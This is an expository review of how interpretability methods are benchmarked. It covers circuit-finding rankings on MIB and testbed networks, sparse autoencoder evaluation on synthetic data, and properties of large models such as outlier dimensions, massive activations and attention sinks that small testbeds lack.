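Even the 0.50 correlation is uncertain. With ten rows, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The rows also aren't independent, since most of the methods are variants of attribution patching. One row is the random baseline, which any sensible method should beat. Without that row, the correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.35, or from 0.12 to −0.03 if exact patching is included.

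Eight of the rows have scores for all four language models. On those rows, scores on the known circuit correlate with scores on the language models at 0.60 for GPT-2 small, 0.73 for Qwen, 0.67 for Gemma and 0.64 for Llama. The agreement is moderate and does not clearly decline as the models get larger. But four models are too few to establish a trend, and the eight rows leave out the method that moved most.

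### Could the reversals come from the scores?

The clearest sign that the rankings depend on the metric comes from the choice of replacement activations. On the known circuit, EAP has a slightly higher AUROC with average activations (0.78) than with activations from counterfactual inputs (0.73). On the language models, which are scored by CMD, counterfactual inputs do better in all eleven combinations of task and model. Mueller and colleagues expected this because CMD also uses counterfactual inputs, so EAP estimates the effects under the same conditions in which CMD measures them. AUROC involves no ablation, so it doesn't give counterfactual inputs this advantage.

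Changing the score can also reorder the methods within a single language model. On the IOI task in Qwen, plain EAP comes fourth out of eleven on CMD but last on CPR, behind random scores. Exact patching comes ninth on CMD and third on CPR. The rank correlation between CMD and CPR is 0.53 in Qwen, lower than the 0.69 between Qwen's CMD ranking and the known circuit. In GPT-2 small it is 0.91, so the choice of score matters less there. Part of the difference between the CMD and CPR rankings comes from how MIB builds the circuits. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, point out that MIB ranks the edges differently for the two scores.

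A change of score alone can therefore produce a correlation as low as the 0.5 to 0.7 found between a testbed and a language model. This would fit the high agreement between GPT-2 small and Qwen (0.92 without exact patching), since both are scored with CMD. But that agreement could also arise because language models resemble each other more than they resemble the testbed.

Differences between the scores cannot explain every change in ranking. Exact patching ranks first on GPT-2 small and ninth on Qwen on the same task and by the same score, so its ranking does not transfer even between two language models. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because exact patching is so slow. This explanation is more plausible for Qwen than for the known circuit, whose network has only six layers. They also note that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect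 of removing many together. However, EAP has the same limitation, and UGS, which considers many edges at once, does not rank first.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by calculating CMD on the testbed network too. If exact patching still did badly there, the cause would be the network or the estimates. If it did well, the low AUROC would reflect the difference between finding every true edge and finding enough of them to reproduce the behavior. Repeating the comparison on many testbed networks, with equal numbers of examples for every method, would show whether the 0.28 is typical.

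### Newer methods

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, an open competition based on MIB, extended the comparison on language models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports entries from three teams, covering eight circuit-finding methods. None of the entries has a score on the known circuit.

One team averaged the scores of several existing methods, and its best combination had the competition's highest CPR on GPT-2 small (2.43, against 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs). Nikankin's team kept the EAP-IG-inputs scores but changed how it selected edges. It recalculated the scores on resampled training data and dropped edges whose effects changed sign. This gave excellent CMDs on IOI, between 0.01 and 0.04 on all four models. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, though, the CMD was worse than that of ordinary EAP-IG-inputs (0.45, against 0.14).

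The third team's method, Isolating Path Effects, intervenes on whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Its IOI results resemble those of exact patching, with a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small and 0.57 on Qwen, and a CPR that falls from 2.24 to 0.35. The Qwen results do not fit Arad and colleagues' description of all the entries as matching or beating the strongest baselines. Exact patching's drop is less likely to be a fluke now that a second method does very well on GPT-2 small and badly on Qwen. This also suggests caution about methods tested mainly on GPT-2 small. Arad and colleagues see no clear winner overall, because the best method depends on the score.

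A learned-mask method from *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) took first place on MIB's leaderboard, averaging 5.6 on the hidden test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method trains a single ranking of edges to work at every circuit size by picking a random size at each training step.

The lead is harder to interpret because these are CPR scores. A score of 1 would match the full model, so an average of 5.6 means that the circuits favor the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Training also directly maximizes the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers, which is what CPR measures. The result shows that the method is very good at finding edges that help with the task, but it doesn't show that the method finds the model's own circuit.

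Arora and colleagues themselves criticize CPR because it has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some sizes can hide failures at others, and because large circuits dominate it. Half of its weight lies on circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges. CMD uses the same ten sizes, so it has the same imbalance, although the circuits researchers hope to understand are usually much smaller. As an alternative, Arora and colleagues measure how often a circuit favors the right answer, giving small circuits more weight, and report that their method does well on this measure too.

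*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses CMD on Llama-3.1 to test RelP, a method that changes how gradients pass back through the network. It finds that RelP works well for edges between large components.

Other recent work tests new methods on known circuits. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) train a graph neural network (a network that takes graphs as input) to recognize circuit edges, using InterpBench-style networks with known circuits. On 16 others, its median AUROC is 0.946. A second method, which needs no known circuits for training, reaches 0.950.

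Transfer is a particular concern for the first of these methods because it learns from answer keys, which language models don't have. It could be used on language models only by applying what it learned from small artificial networks, and some of what it learned may be artifacts of the special training that produced those networks. Tan and colleagues restrict their conclusions to such networks and recommend testing on larger, real models with measures like faithfulness.

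Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose CircuitLasso, which records activations on many inputs and uses sparse regression to predict later components from a few earlier ones, without interventions. On InterpBench, CircuitLasso is about as accurate as EAP-IG, measured by how many edges differ between the recovered circuit and the true one, and it takes much less compute.

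Like CircuitLasso, information flow routes use no interventions. They scored fairly well on MIB's known circuit but not on most of its language models. CircuitLasso works differently and may not have the same problem. But Yin and colleagues acknowledge that masking methods optimize faithfulness directly and offer guarantees that CircuitLasso does not, and they leave an experimental comparison to future work. Scoring CircuitLasso by CMD on MIB's language models would show whether its InterpBench result holds there.

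## What changes when a network has more features than dimensions?

Compiled networks have no superposition, so a researcher can read or erase one variable without affecting the others. This is harder in trained networks, where features probably overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trace the study of superposition to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which examined how it works in toy models.

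### Three features in two dimensions

The effects are easiest to see with three features in two dimensions. Spread out evenly, their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

Each direction has length 1, and the cosine between any two is −0.5. With perpendicular directions it would be 0.

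Suppose a researcher wants to ablate feature 1 by removing its direction from the activation $a$:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot d_1)\,d_1$$

If only feature 2 fires, then $a = d_2$, and ablating feature 1 leaves $(0, \sqrt{3}/2)$. This removes a quarter of feature 2's squared length, which falls from 1 to 3/4. The same happens when only feature 3 fires. If features 2 and 3 fire together at equal strength, their sum is $(-1, 0)$, and the ablation removes all of it. The experiment would then show a large effect, suggesting that the network was using feature 1 even though feature 1 never fired.

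Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property off the activations, run into a similar problem. Reading along $d_1$ gives $c_1 - \frac{1}{2}c_2 - \frac{1}{2}c_3$, where $c_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. If feature 1 fires at strength 1 and feature 2 at strength 2, the reading is zero, as if feature 1 were absent. The probe could instead use a direction perpendicular to $d_2$, but because the three directions sum to zero, this doubles the interference from feature 3 relative to the signal from feature 1. Such a probe would work perfectly on texts where feature 3 is inactive but could fail on others. When all three features fire equally, the activation is zero, just as when none of them fires, so no probe could tell these cases apart.

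Steering means adding a direction to the activations to change the model's behavior. If feature 2 is firing at strength 1 and a researcher adds $2d_1$ to promote feature 1, the reading along $d_2$ drops from 1 to 0, which hides feature 2 from any part of the network that reads along $d_2$.

Overlapping features can still be read fairly accurately if they rarely fire together. When only one of the three fires, its reading is positive and the other two are negative, so a threshold at zero identifies it. In a large network, each pair of features overlaps much less than in this example, but many features fire at once and the small overlaps add up.

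### 16,384 features in 768 dimensions

SynthSAEBench reproduces this situation at a larger scale. On average, 34 of its 16,384 features fire on each sample. The most frequent fire on up to 40% of samples, and the rarest on about one in 2,000. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arrange 10,880 of the features in 128 trees of parents and children, much as "dog" is a parent of "golden retriever". Each feature above the bottom level has four children, and only one can fire at a time, just as an animal cannot be both a dog and a bird.

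A feature's cosine with its closest neighbor averages about 0.15, so removing one direction reduces the neighbor's squared length by only about 2%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would have a similar amount of overlap if it stored a billion features, though nobody knows how many it stores.

By a rough calculation, these small overlaps add up to enough interference to cause false alarms. The activations have an average length of 28, so the reading along an inactive feature's direction typically varies by about $28/\sqrt{768} \approx 1$, while a feature that fires usually has a strength of 4 to 5. If the interference follows a bell curve, a threshold of 3 would produce about 20 false alarms per sample, compared with 34 true firings. Lowering the threshold to 2 would detect more true firings but raise the false alarms to several hundred.

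Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs on this data. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, the units that ideally stand for one feature each. They chose this number because SAEs for language models probably also have far fewer latents than there are true features. They used two measures of how well the SAEs found the features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosines between their directions. The F1 score combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of the feature's firings that the latent detects).

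Besides the Matryoshka SAE's good features and poor reconstruction, the data reproduce four known behaviors of SAEs on language models:

- Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstruct very well but do badly at probing.
- SAE latents are worse classifiers than supervised probes. The best SAE reaches an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the raw activations averages 0.974.
- Allowing more latents to fire raises recall and lowers precision.
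- Two popular designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, perform about equally well.

The probes scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features despite the same overlap. The activations therefore retain enough information about these features that overlap alone can't explain the SAEs' errors. But the probes were trained with labels, and an SAE has to find the features without them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test. They argue that an SAE that fails when features really are directions is unlikely to work on a language model, where features may not be directions. This is persuasive if the synthetic data are easier in every way that matters. But the researchers had to guess how many features there are, how correlated they are and how much they overlap, and they acknowledge that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to model. If a language model has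 less overlap than they assumed, an SAE could do better there than on the benchmark.

### Why matching pursuit fails

The benchmark also offers an explanation for the odd results of matching-pursuit SAEs. An ordinary SAE decides which latents fire by looking at the activation once. A matching-pursuit SAE picks the latent whose direction $w$ best fits the activation, subtracts that part, and repeats the process on the remainder:

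$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (w \cdot r_t)\,w$$

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the number of dimensions from 768 to values between 256 and 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. Matching-pursuit SAEs then reconstructed the activations better, even as their MCC and F1 fell, while the other SAEs reconstructed them less well. The researchers conclude that matching-pursuit SAEs exploit the overlap to fit the activations without learning the features.

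In the three-feature example, a dictionary with the directions right, left, up and down can rebuild any activation in the plane exactly in two steps, even though only "right" is a true feature. Each step works on what is left of the activation, regardless of which features produced it.

This finding goes further than the five familiar behaviors because researchers could not have made it on a language model, where they don't know the true features and can't vary the overlap while holding everything else fixed. But it only explains what happens in synthetic data. On language models, the same SAEs also reconstruct well and perform poorly at probing, which fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it.

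The ranking of SAE designs can change even on the same synthetic data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes a separate run on SynthSAEBench, in which the Matryoshka SAE recovered features worst of four designs, slightly behind BatchTopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found the Matryoshka design best of five. The two papers trained the SAEs with different settings and measured recovery differently, so the results could both be correct, but a ranking on SynthSAEBench means little without those details.

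### Checking the benchmarks against the truth

Researchers who compare SAEs on real language models have to use proxy scores, most of them collected in a suite called SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of these scores and used SynthSAEBench to check whether three of them track ground truth; the other three need natural language or a real model. He trained 35 SAEs of five designs and correlated their MCC and F1 with their proxy scores. He also built a perfect SAE, whose latents match the 4,096 most frequent features exactly.

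Sparse probing did fairly well. It trains a classifier on the few latents most informative about a concept and measures the classifier's accuracy. With 16 latents, the rank correlation with MCC was 0.49 for single features and 0.87 for combinations such as "feature A and feature B". For features that the SAEs had no room to learn, the correlation was close to zero, as it should be. But sparse probing is poor at separating good SAEs from better ones. On single features, nearly all the trained SAEs scored above 0.99, while their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

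The sparse probing score also does not depend on the SAE's dictionary of directions. Chanin shuffled the dictionary of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B so that every latent was paired with the wrong direction, and the score barely changed (0.857 against 0.858). The score tracked the ground truth among the synthetic SAEs because those that detected features better also tended to have better directions.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) did much worse. This test starts with a biased probe, for example one trained to recognize doctors from texts in which all the doctors are men and all the others are women. It then switches off the $N$ latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. At the usual setting of $N = 10$, the perfect SAE ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The correlation between SCR scores and MCC was 0.65 at this setting but −0.64 at $N = 500$, where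 better SAEs tended to get worse scores.

A likely reason is that a perfect SAE needs only one latent for each feature. If the unwanted attribute is a single feature, switching off ten latents removes that feature and nine others. If an SAE spreads the attribute over ten latents, switching them off would remove less unrelated information.

Chanin then repeated the test on three variants of the synthetic model, training five new SAEs for each. The table shows how each score correlates with MCC across the trained SAEs, at the usual settings.

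| Synthetic model | Trained SAEs | SCR | Sparse probing, single features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35 | +0.65 | +0.49 |
| Firing strengths vary more | 5 | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| Features fire half as often | 5 | +0.30 | 0.00 |
| Features fire 1.5 times as often | 5 | −0.10 | +1.00 |

A researcher who tested SCR only on the variant with more varied firing strengths would have endorsed it, and one who tested it only on the variant with more frequent firing would have rejected it. Both variants are reasonable, and nobody knows which is closer to a language model. A proxy that passes on one synthetic model may therefore fail on another that differs in a single statistic.

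The size of this difference in correlation is uncertain. Chanin considers it too large for the random choice of tasks to explain, but the choice of SAEs adds more randomness. With five SAEs, swapping two neighbors in the ranking is enough to lower a perfect correlation to 0.90. By the usual approximate test, correlations of 0.90 and −0.10 from two groups of five do not differ significantly. The correlation for sparse probing, which Chanin recommends, varies just as widely, from 0.00 to 1.00. He attributes the 0.00 to an irregular relation between MCC and the number of active latents in that variant. Repeating the comparison with 35 SAEs per variant would show how much of either difference is real.

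The stronger evidence against SCR comes from a real model, Gemma-2-2B. Chanin trained four SAEs on it and scored them repeatedly during training. At $N = 500$, SCR scores fell as training went on, and at $N = 10$ they fell for two of the four. Unless training was making the SAEs worse, SCR was moving opposite to their quality, which agrees with the testbed result on synthetic data at large $N$.

For the scores that pass, Chanin says he cannot be certain they are correct on language models, where there may be biases that can't be seen without ground truth. This uncertainty also makes it hard to check whether rankings of SAE designs transfer. When he compared very different SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the rankings from different scores agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.44. For similar variants of the Matryoshka SAE, the average was only 0.08. If a synthetic ranking of such variants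 disagreed with one from SAEBench, we would have no good reason to attribute the disagreement to the synthetic data.

### Random baselines on real activations

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* takes a different approach to the missing ground truth. It compares the scores of normal SAEs with those of three versions in which part of the SAE can't learn freely. One keeps its dictionary of directions fixed at random values, and another does the same with its encoder, the part that decides which latents fire. In the third, "soft-frozen" version, the directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

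The table shows results for a BatchTopK SAE in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Causal editing tests, for example, whether changing latents can switch the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing (one latent) | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
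| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's claim that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each version had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons could easily have missed real differences. The gaps are still surprisingly small, given that the baselines could not learn half of what SAEs are supposed to learn. The paper suggests that a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries will contain some that correlate with a concept by chance.

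The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a true feature, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. The fully trained SAEs in Chanin's synthetic tests had average cosines between 0.56 and 0.79. Raising the limit to 0.95, which leaves room for a cosine of only about 0.31, lowered the editing score to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. Partial learning therefore explains some of the baseline's success but probably not all of it.

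Chanin's audit includes a harsher control for Gemma-2-2B, an SAE whose encoder and directions are both random. This SAE scored 0.29 on causal editing, against 0.70 for the trained SAE, but still scored 0.74 on sparse probing with five latents, against 0.86 for the trained SAE. The editing test can clearly distinguish a trained SAE from a fully random one. A high score does not show that an SAE has found the model's features, because SAEs with only the encoder or only the directions random can also score fairly well.

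In the paper's synthetic experiments, a design called TopK recovered far more features than the other three. When all 3,200 features fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the others recovered almost none. When some features fired much more often than others, TopK recovered 43%, against 7–9% for the rest. On Gemma-2-2B, however, the handicapped versions of TopK performed nearly as well as the fully trained one, as they had for other designs. The paper concludes that TopK's advantage was an artifact of the simple synthetic setup.

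That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The Gemma comparison used the same scores that, according to the paper, can't certify feature learning, so it can't show whether TopK recovers more of Gemma's features than other designs do. TopK also recovered features best in the paper's run on SynthSAEBench, which has correlated and hierarchical features, so its advantage isn't limited to the simplest synthetic data. It is still unknown whether that advantage extends to language models.

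### Supervised directions and raw dimensions

Besides comparing circuit-finding methods, MIB has a track for finding where a model stores a particular variable. Mueller and colleagues first hypothesize how the model solves a task, for instance by carrying the one when it adds two-digit numbers. They then look for features that hold the variable and test them with interchange interventions. For example, 17 + 25 requires a carry and 30 + 47 does not. If the researchers copy the carry features from the second sum into a run on the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of interventions that produce the predicted answer.

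Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the hypothesis as supervision to learn directions that make these interventions succeed. The alternatives learn a mask that selects the useful units from an existing set, such as SAE latents or the raw activation dimensions. The table shows average scores across the layers of Llama-3.1 8B.

| Variable | DAS | Raw dimensions | SAE latents | Whole activation |
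|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, color questions | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Position of the answer, easy science questions | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Carry in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |

Mueller and colleagues tested SAEs on eight variables in both Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. SAE latents had lower average scores than raw dimensions in all 16 cases. In the best layer, they scored higher in three cases, by one point each. DAS had the highest average in every case except the carry variable in Gemma, where no method did better than chance.

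DAS has an advantage because it is trained to maximize the same measure used in the benchmark, so Mueller and colleagues treat it as an upper reference point for methods that learn features without supervision. Comparing SAE latents with raw dimensions is fairer, since both use the same kind of mask.

It is also the more surprising result. In the three-feature example, features 2 and 3 each use both dimensions, so swapping raw dimensions to replace one of them disturbs the other features. An SAE that had found the three features would let us replace one without disturbing the others. If language models store their variables as overlapping directions and SAEs recover those directions, swapping SAE latents should work better than swapping raw dimensions.

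One possible explanation is that the SAEs have not found the right directions. SynthSAEBench makes this plausible, because SAEs fall short there even though every feature is a direction by construction. But the hypothesized variables may not correspond to a few features, or may not exist in the model at all. Mueller and colleagues raise this possibility for the carry, and also suggest that the model might store it in a nonlinear form. MIB can't distinguish between these explanations because its answer key describes an algorithm the model might use, and nobody knows which features the model actually has.

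## Which properties of large models are missing from small testbeds?

In MIB, masks over raw activation dimensions worked better than masks over SAE latents. This may be because a few dimensions stand out from the rest in trained language models. If features were spread evenly over the dimensions, no single dimension would matter much. The builders of the testbeds described so far did not set out to include such standout dimensions. Large models also have several other properties that small testbeds lack, some due to size and others due to the training data or training method.

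### Outlier dimensions

*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) studied outlier dimensions because they interfere with compressing a model to 8-bit numbers. One very large value stretches the range so far that many small values round to zero. The paper counted a dimension as an outlier if its values reached a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% of token positions. Models with up to 13 billion parameters had at most seven outlier dimensions.

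The share of layers with outliers jumped from 65% to 100% between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, but the increase is smooth when plotted against perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. The number of outlier dimensions also tracks perplexity more consistently than it tracks size.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites a later finding, by Ahmadian and colleagues in 2023, that outliers depend on training conditions and are not an inherent product of size. It also cites Park and colleagues, who changed the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers.

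Outlier dimensions can mislead any method that compares vectors by similarity. Suppose two vectors with 4,096 dimensions are unrelated except that they share six values twenty times larger than the rest. Their cosine similarity is about 0.37 instead of roughly 0. This could be one reason information flow routes, which rely on similarity, did so badly on MIB's larger models, though MIB doesn't test this explanation.

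### Massive activations

Massive activations are far larger than outlier dimensions, and they occur at only a few tokens rather than at most of them. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found at most four among the roughly 40,000 activations that a short text produces in one layer of Llama 2 7B. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. They always occur in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first period or line break. The paper also found massive activations in other models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 70B. The chat version of Llama 2 7B has them at the same kinds of token as the original, so post-training doesn't seem to have moved them. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that in Gemma 3 they can exceed 65,536, roughly the largest number that a common 16-bit format can hold.

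How important these activations appear depends on the choice of ablation. Setting the four values to zero in Llama 2 7B lowered average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%, while setting them to their means changed almost nothing. An interchange intervention should also have little effect, because the values barely vary between texts. The choice of ablation matters in the same way for InterpBench components that are outside the circuit and add a constant. Language models develop something similar on their own, though in InterpBench these constants looked like an artifact of the training method.

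Massive activations can also distort SAE scores. SAE training penalizes squared error, and by a rough calculation from the published magnitudes, the four values make up over 95% of the summed squares for that short text. An SAE trained on these tokens could remove most of its error by reproducing four nearly constant numbers, so its explained variance would be very high even if it represented the other activations badly. Excluding the affected tokens avoids this.

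Research in 2026 has explained much of how these activations arise. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early MLP layers usually create them and a few late layers cancel them by adding opposite values. In the Llama and Qwen models they studied, the MLP multiplies two projections of the same input. Its output in the affected dimensions is roughly

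$$\lambda\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where $h$ is the token's normalized vector, $s$ is a trigger direction and $\lambda$ is a very large constant. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers transform it in the same way in every text and push it toward $s$. Over 98% of the vocabulary triggers massive activations in first position. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the trigger to a single dimension of the MLP's input.

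Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained variants of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch to find out which design choices matter. Several of them change the normalization, which rescales a token's vector before each attention or MLP block. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

| Variant | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
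| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalization replaced by a function of each value | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Attention heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

These models all have billions of parameters, yet their largest activations range from 153 to 12,275. Changing the normalization nearly removes massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text. A trained model can therefore depend on massive activations even though a model trained without them predicts text just as well.

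McClendon and colleagues separated the effect of training length from that of model size. In Pythia-410M, an open model with saved training checkpoints, they ranked the dimensions by magnitude and measured the largest ratio between neighbors. That ratio rose from about 1 early in training to about 17 at the end, so a few dimensions became much larger than the rest while the model's size stayed the same. They also trained several models of their own, including one with 51 million parameters, but for a much shorter time, and none developed such a gap. They therefore warn that some of their controlled comparisons may not apply to fully trained models.

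Their result on weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step, does agree with the larger experiment. When they switched it off partway through training, the overall scale of the activations kept rising instead of falling. This is at least consistent with the very large activations in the 7-billion-parameter model without weight decay. A small model can thus provide evidence about how a property develops even when it doesn't fully reproduce that property.

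The affected dimensions also depend on the random seed. Three versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in seed had no dimension in common among their top three. A claim about a particular dimension may therefore fail to transfer even to a model of the same size and design.

### Attention sinks

An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to attend to something. It often puts most of its weight on the first token or a punctuation mark, which researchers call an attention sink. A researcher who uses attention weights to judge where information comes from would greatly overestimate the importance of these tokens. Multiplying each weight by the length of the vector that the head would bring in from that token helps, because this discounts tokens that contribute little.

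Sinks and massive activations usually occur at the same tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues argued in 2024 that massive activations draw attention to their tokens. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) gives some evidence that the massive activations come first. They appear two layers before the sinks in GPT-2, one layer before in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. But the 7-billion-parameter variants show that sinks can form without massive activations. Among the normalization variants, the model in which sinks are most common has a largest activation of only 153.

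Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute attention sinks mainly to the number of dimensions per head and the lengths of the training texts. Sinks almost disappeared when heads had only 8 dimensions. Testbed networks with very small heads and short inputs may therefore lack sinks for reasons other than their low parameter count. Builders could probably give them sinks without making them nearly as large as a language model.

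### Features with more than one dimension

SynthSAEBench represents every feature as a single direction, but some features of language models seem to need at least two dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is day 0, day $k$ lies roughly at

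$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

Ablating one direction of this circle can give misleading results. Without the second coordinate, Tuesday lands on the same point as Sunday, Wednesday as Saturday, and Thursday as Friday, but Monday doesn't move. A researcher who tested only prompts about Monday would conclude that the ablated direction was irrelevant to days of the week.

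SAEs also handle circles awkwardly. Two latents could span the circle, but both would have to fire for most days, and SAE training penalizes this. So an SAE will probably cover the circle with many latents that point in similar directions. This leaves no clear correct answer for scores such as the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each latent with one true direction.

Engels and colleagues looked for multi-dimensional features by grouping latents with similar directions. The method worked on toy data with planted features before they applied it to language models, so this testbed success did carry over. However, they found few other interpretable examples, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

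To test whether models use the circles, the researchers changed only the position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this affected the answers to questions such as "Two days from Monday is" almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles, so they aren't specific to large models, but it doesn't seem able to use them for this task. It answered only 8 of 49 such questions correctly, about as many as guessing would, while Llama 3 8B answered 29.

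### Circuit analysis in Chinchilla

We can know which properties small testbeds lack without knowing how much those properties matter in practice. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, addressed this more directly by applying existing circuit methods to Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. They studied how the model chooses the letter A, B, C or D once it has identified the correct answer.

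They first calculated how much each component's output directly raises the logit of the correct letter. Of the model's 5,200 attention heads and MLP layers, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. They then copied the activations of these 45 components from one question into a run on another question with a different correct letter. This recovered most of the model's performance on the first question. The most interesting components were the "correct letter" heads, which attend to the label of the right answer and copy it to the output.

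Lieberum and colleagues located the components successfully but had more trouble explaining them. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each token it could attend to. They found that three dimensions of these vectors were enough for the correct letter heads to work normally on ordinary questions. They guessed that these dimensions encode "Nth item in a list", so that the head attends to, say, the third label, whatever that label is.

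They tested this by changing the prompts:

- With different punctuation between the answers, the three-dimensional version still worked well.
- With random letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, it recovered only a third to a half of the loss.
- With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly and the correct letter heads didn't seem to contribute.

The heads therefore seem to combine a general notion of list position with something specific to the letters A to D. In a compiled network, by contrast, a variable has the same meaning on every permitted input. A method that labels such variables correctly may still produce labels that are wrong on slightly unusual prompts when it is applied to a language model.

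Smaller versions of Chinchilla couldn't do this task. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would, compared with 68% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Lieberum and colleagues thought this was probably because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, and results from later models support this. Llama-3.1 8B, which has about as many parameters as the smaller Chinchilla, answers 92% of MIB's four-option color questions correctly. These questions differ from the ones Chinchilla was given, but the result shows that a model doesn't always need 70 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions.

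### Attribution graphs and unexplained activations

SAEs offer smaller units than whole heads and MLP layers, but they don't reproduce activations exactly. The BatchTopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* left 15% of the variance unexplained. The unexplained part might contain rare features, circular features that the SAE captures poorly, or something that isn't a feature. A circuit made only of SAE latents leaves out anything the model computes from that part.

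Anthropic's attribution graphs show this gap. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024. The method replaces the MLP layers with a sparse dictionary similar to an SAE and traces how its features influence one another on a single prompt. "Error nodes" represent everything the dictionary misses. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to Sacramento.

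The researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is real progress on a production model, but the figure doesn't measure accuracy, because the researchers judged for themselves what counted as insight and there is no ground truth for the other three quarters. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they don't show why a head attended to one token instead of another.

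### Findings that persist with size

Other evidence suggests that some mechanisms stay much the same as models grow. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In most of these models, induction heads appeared soon after two billion tokens of training. The name movers from the IOI circuit appeared after two to eight billion tokens, about when the models learned the task.

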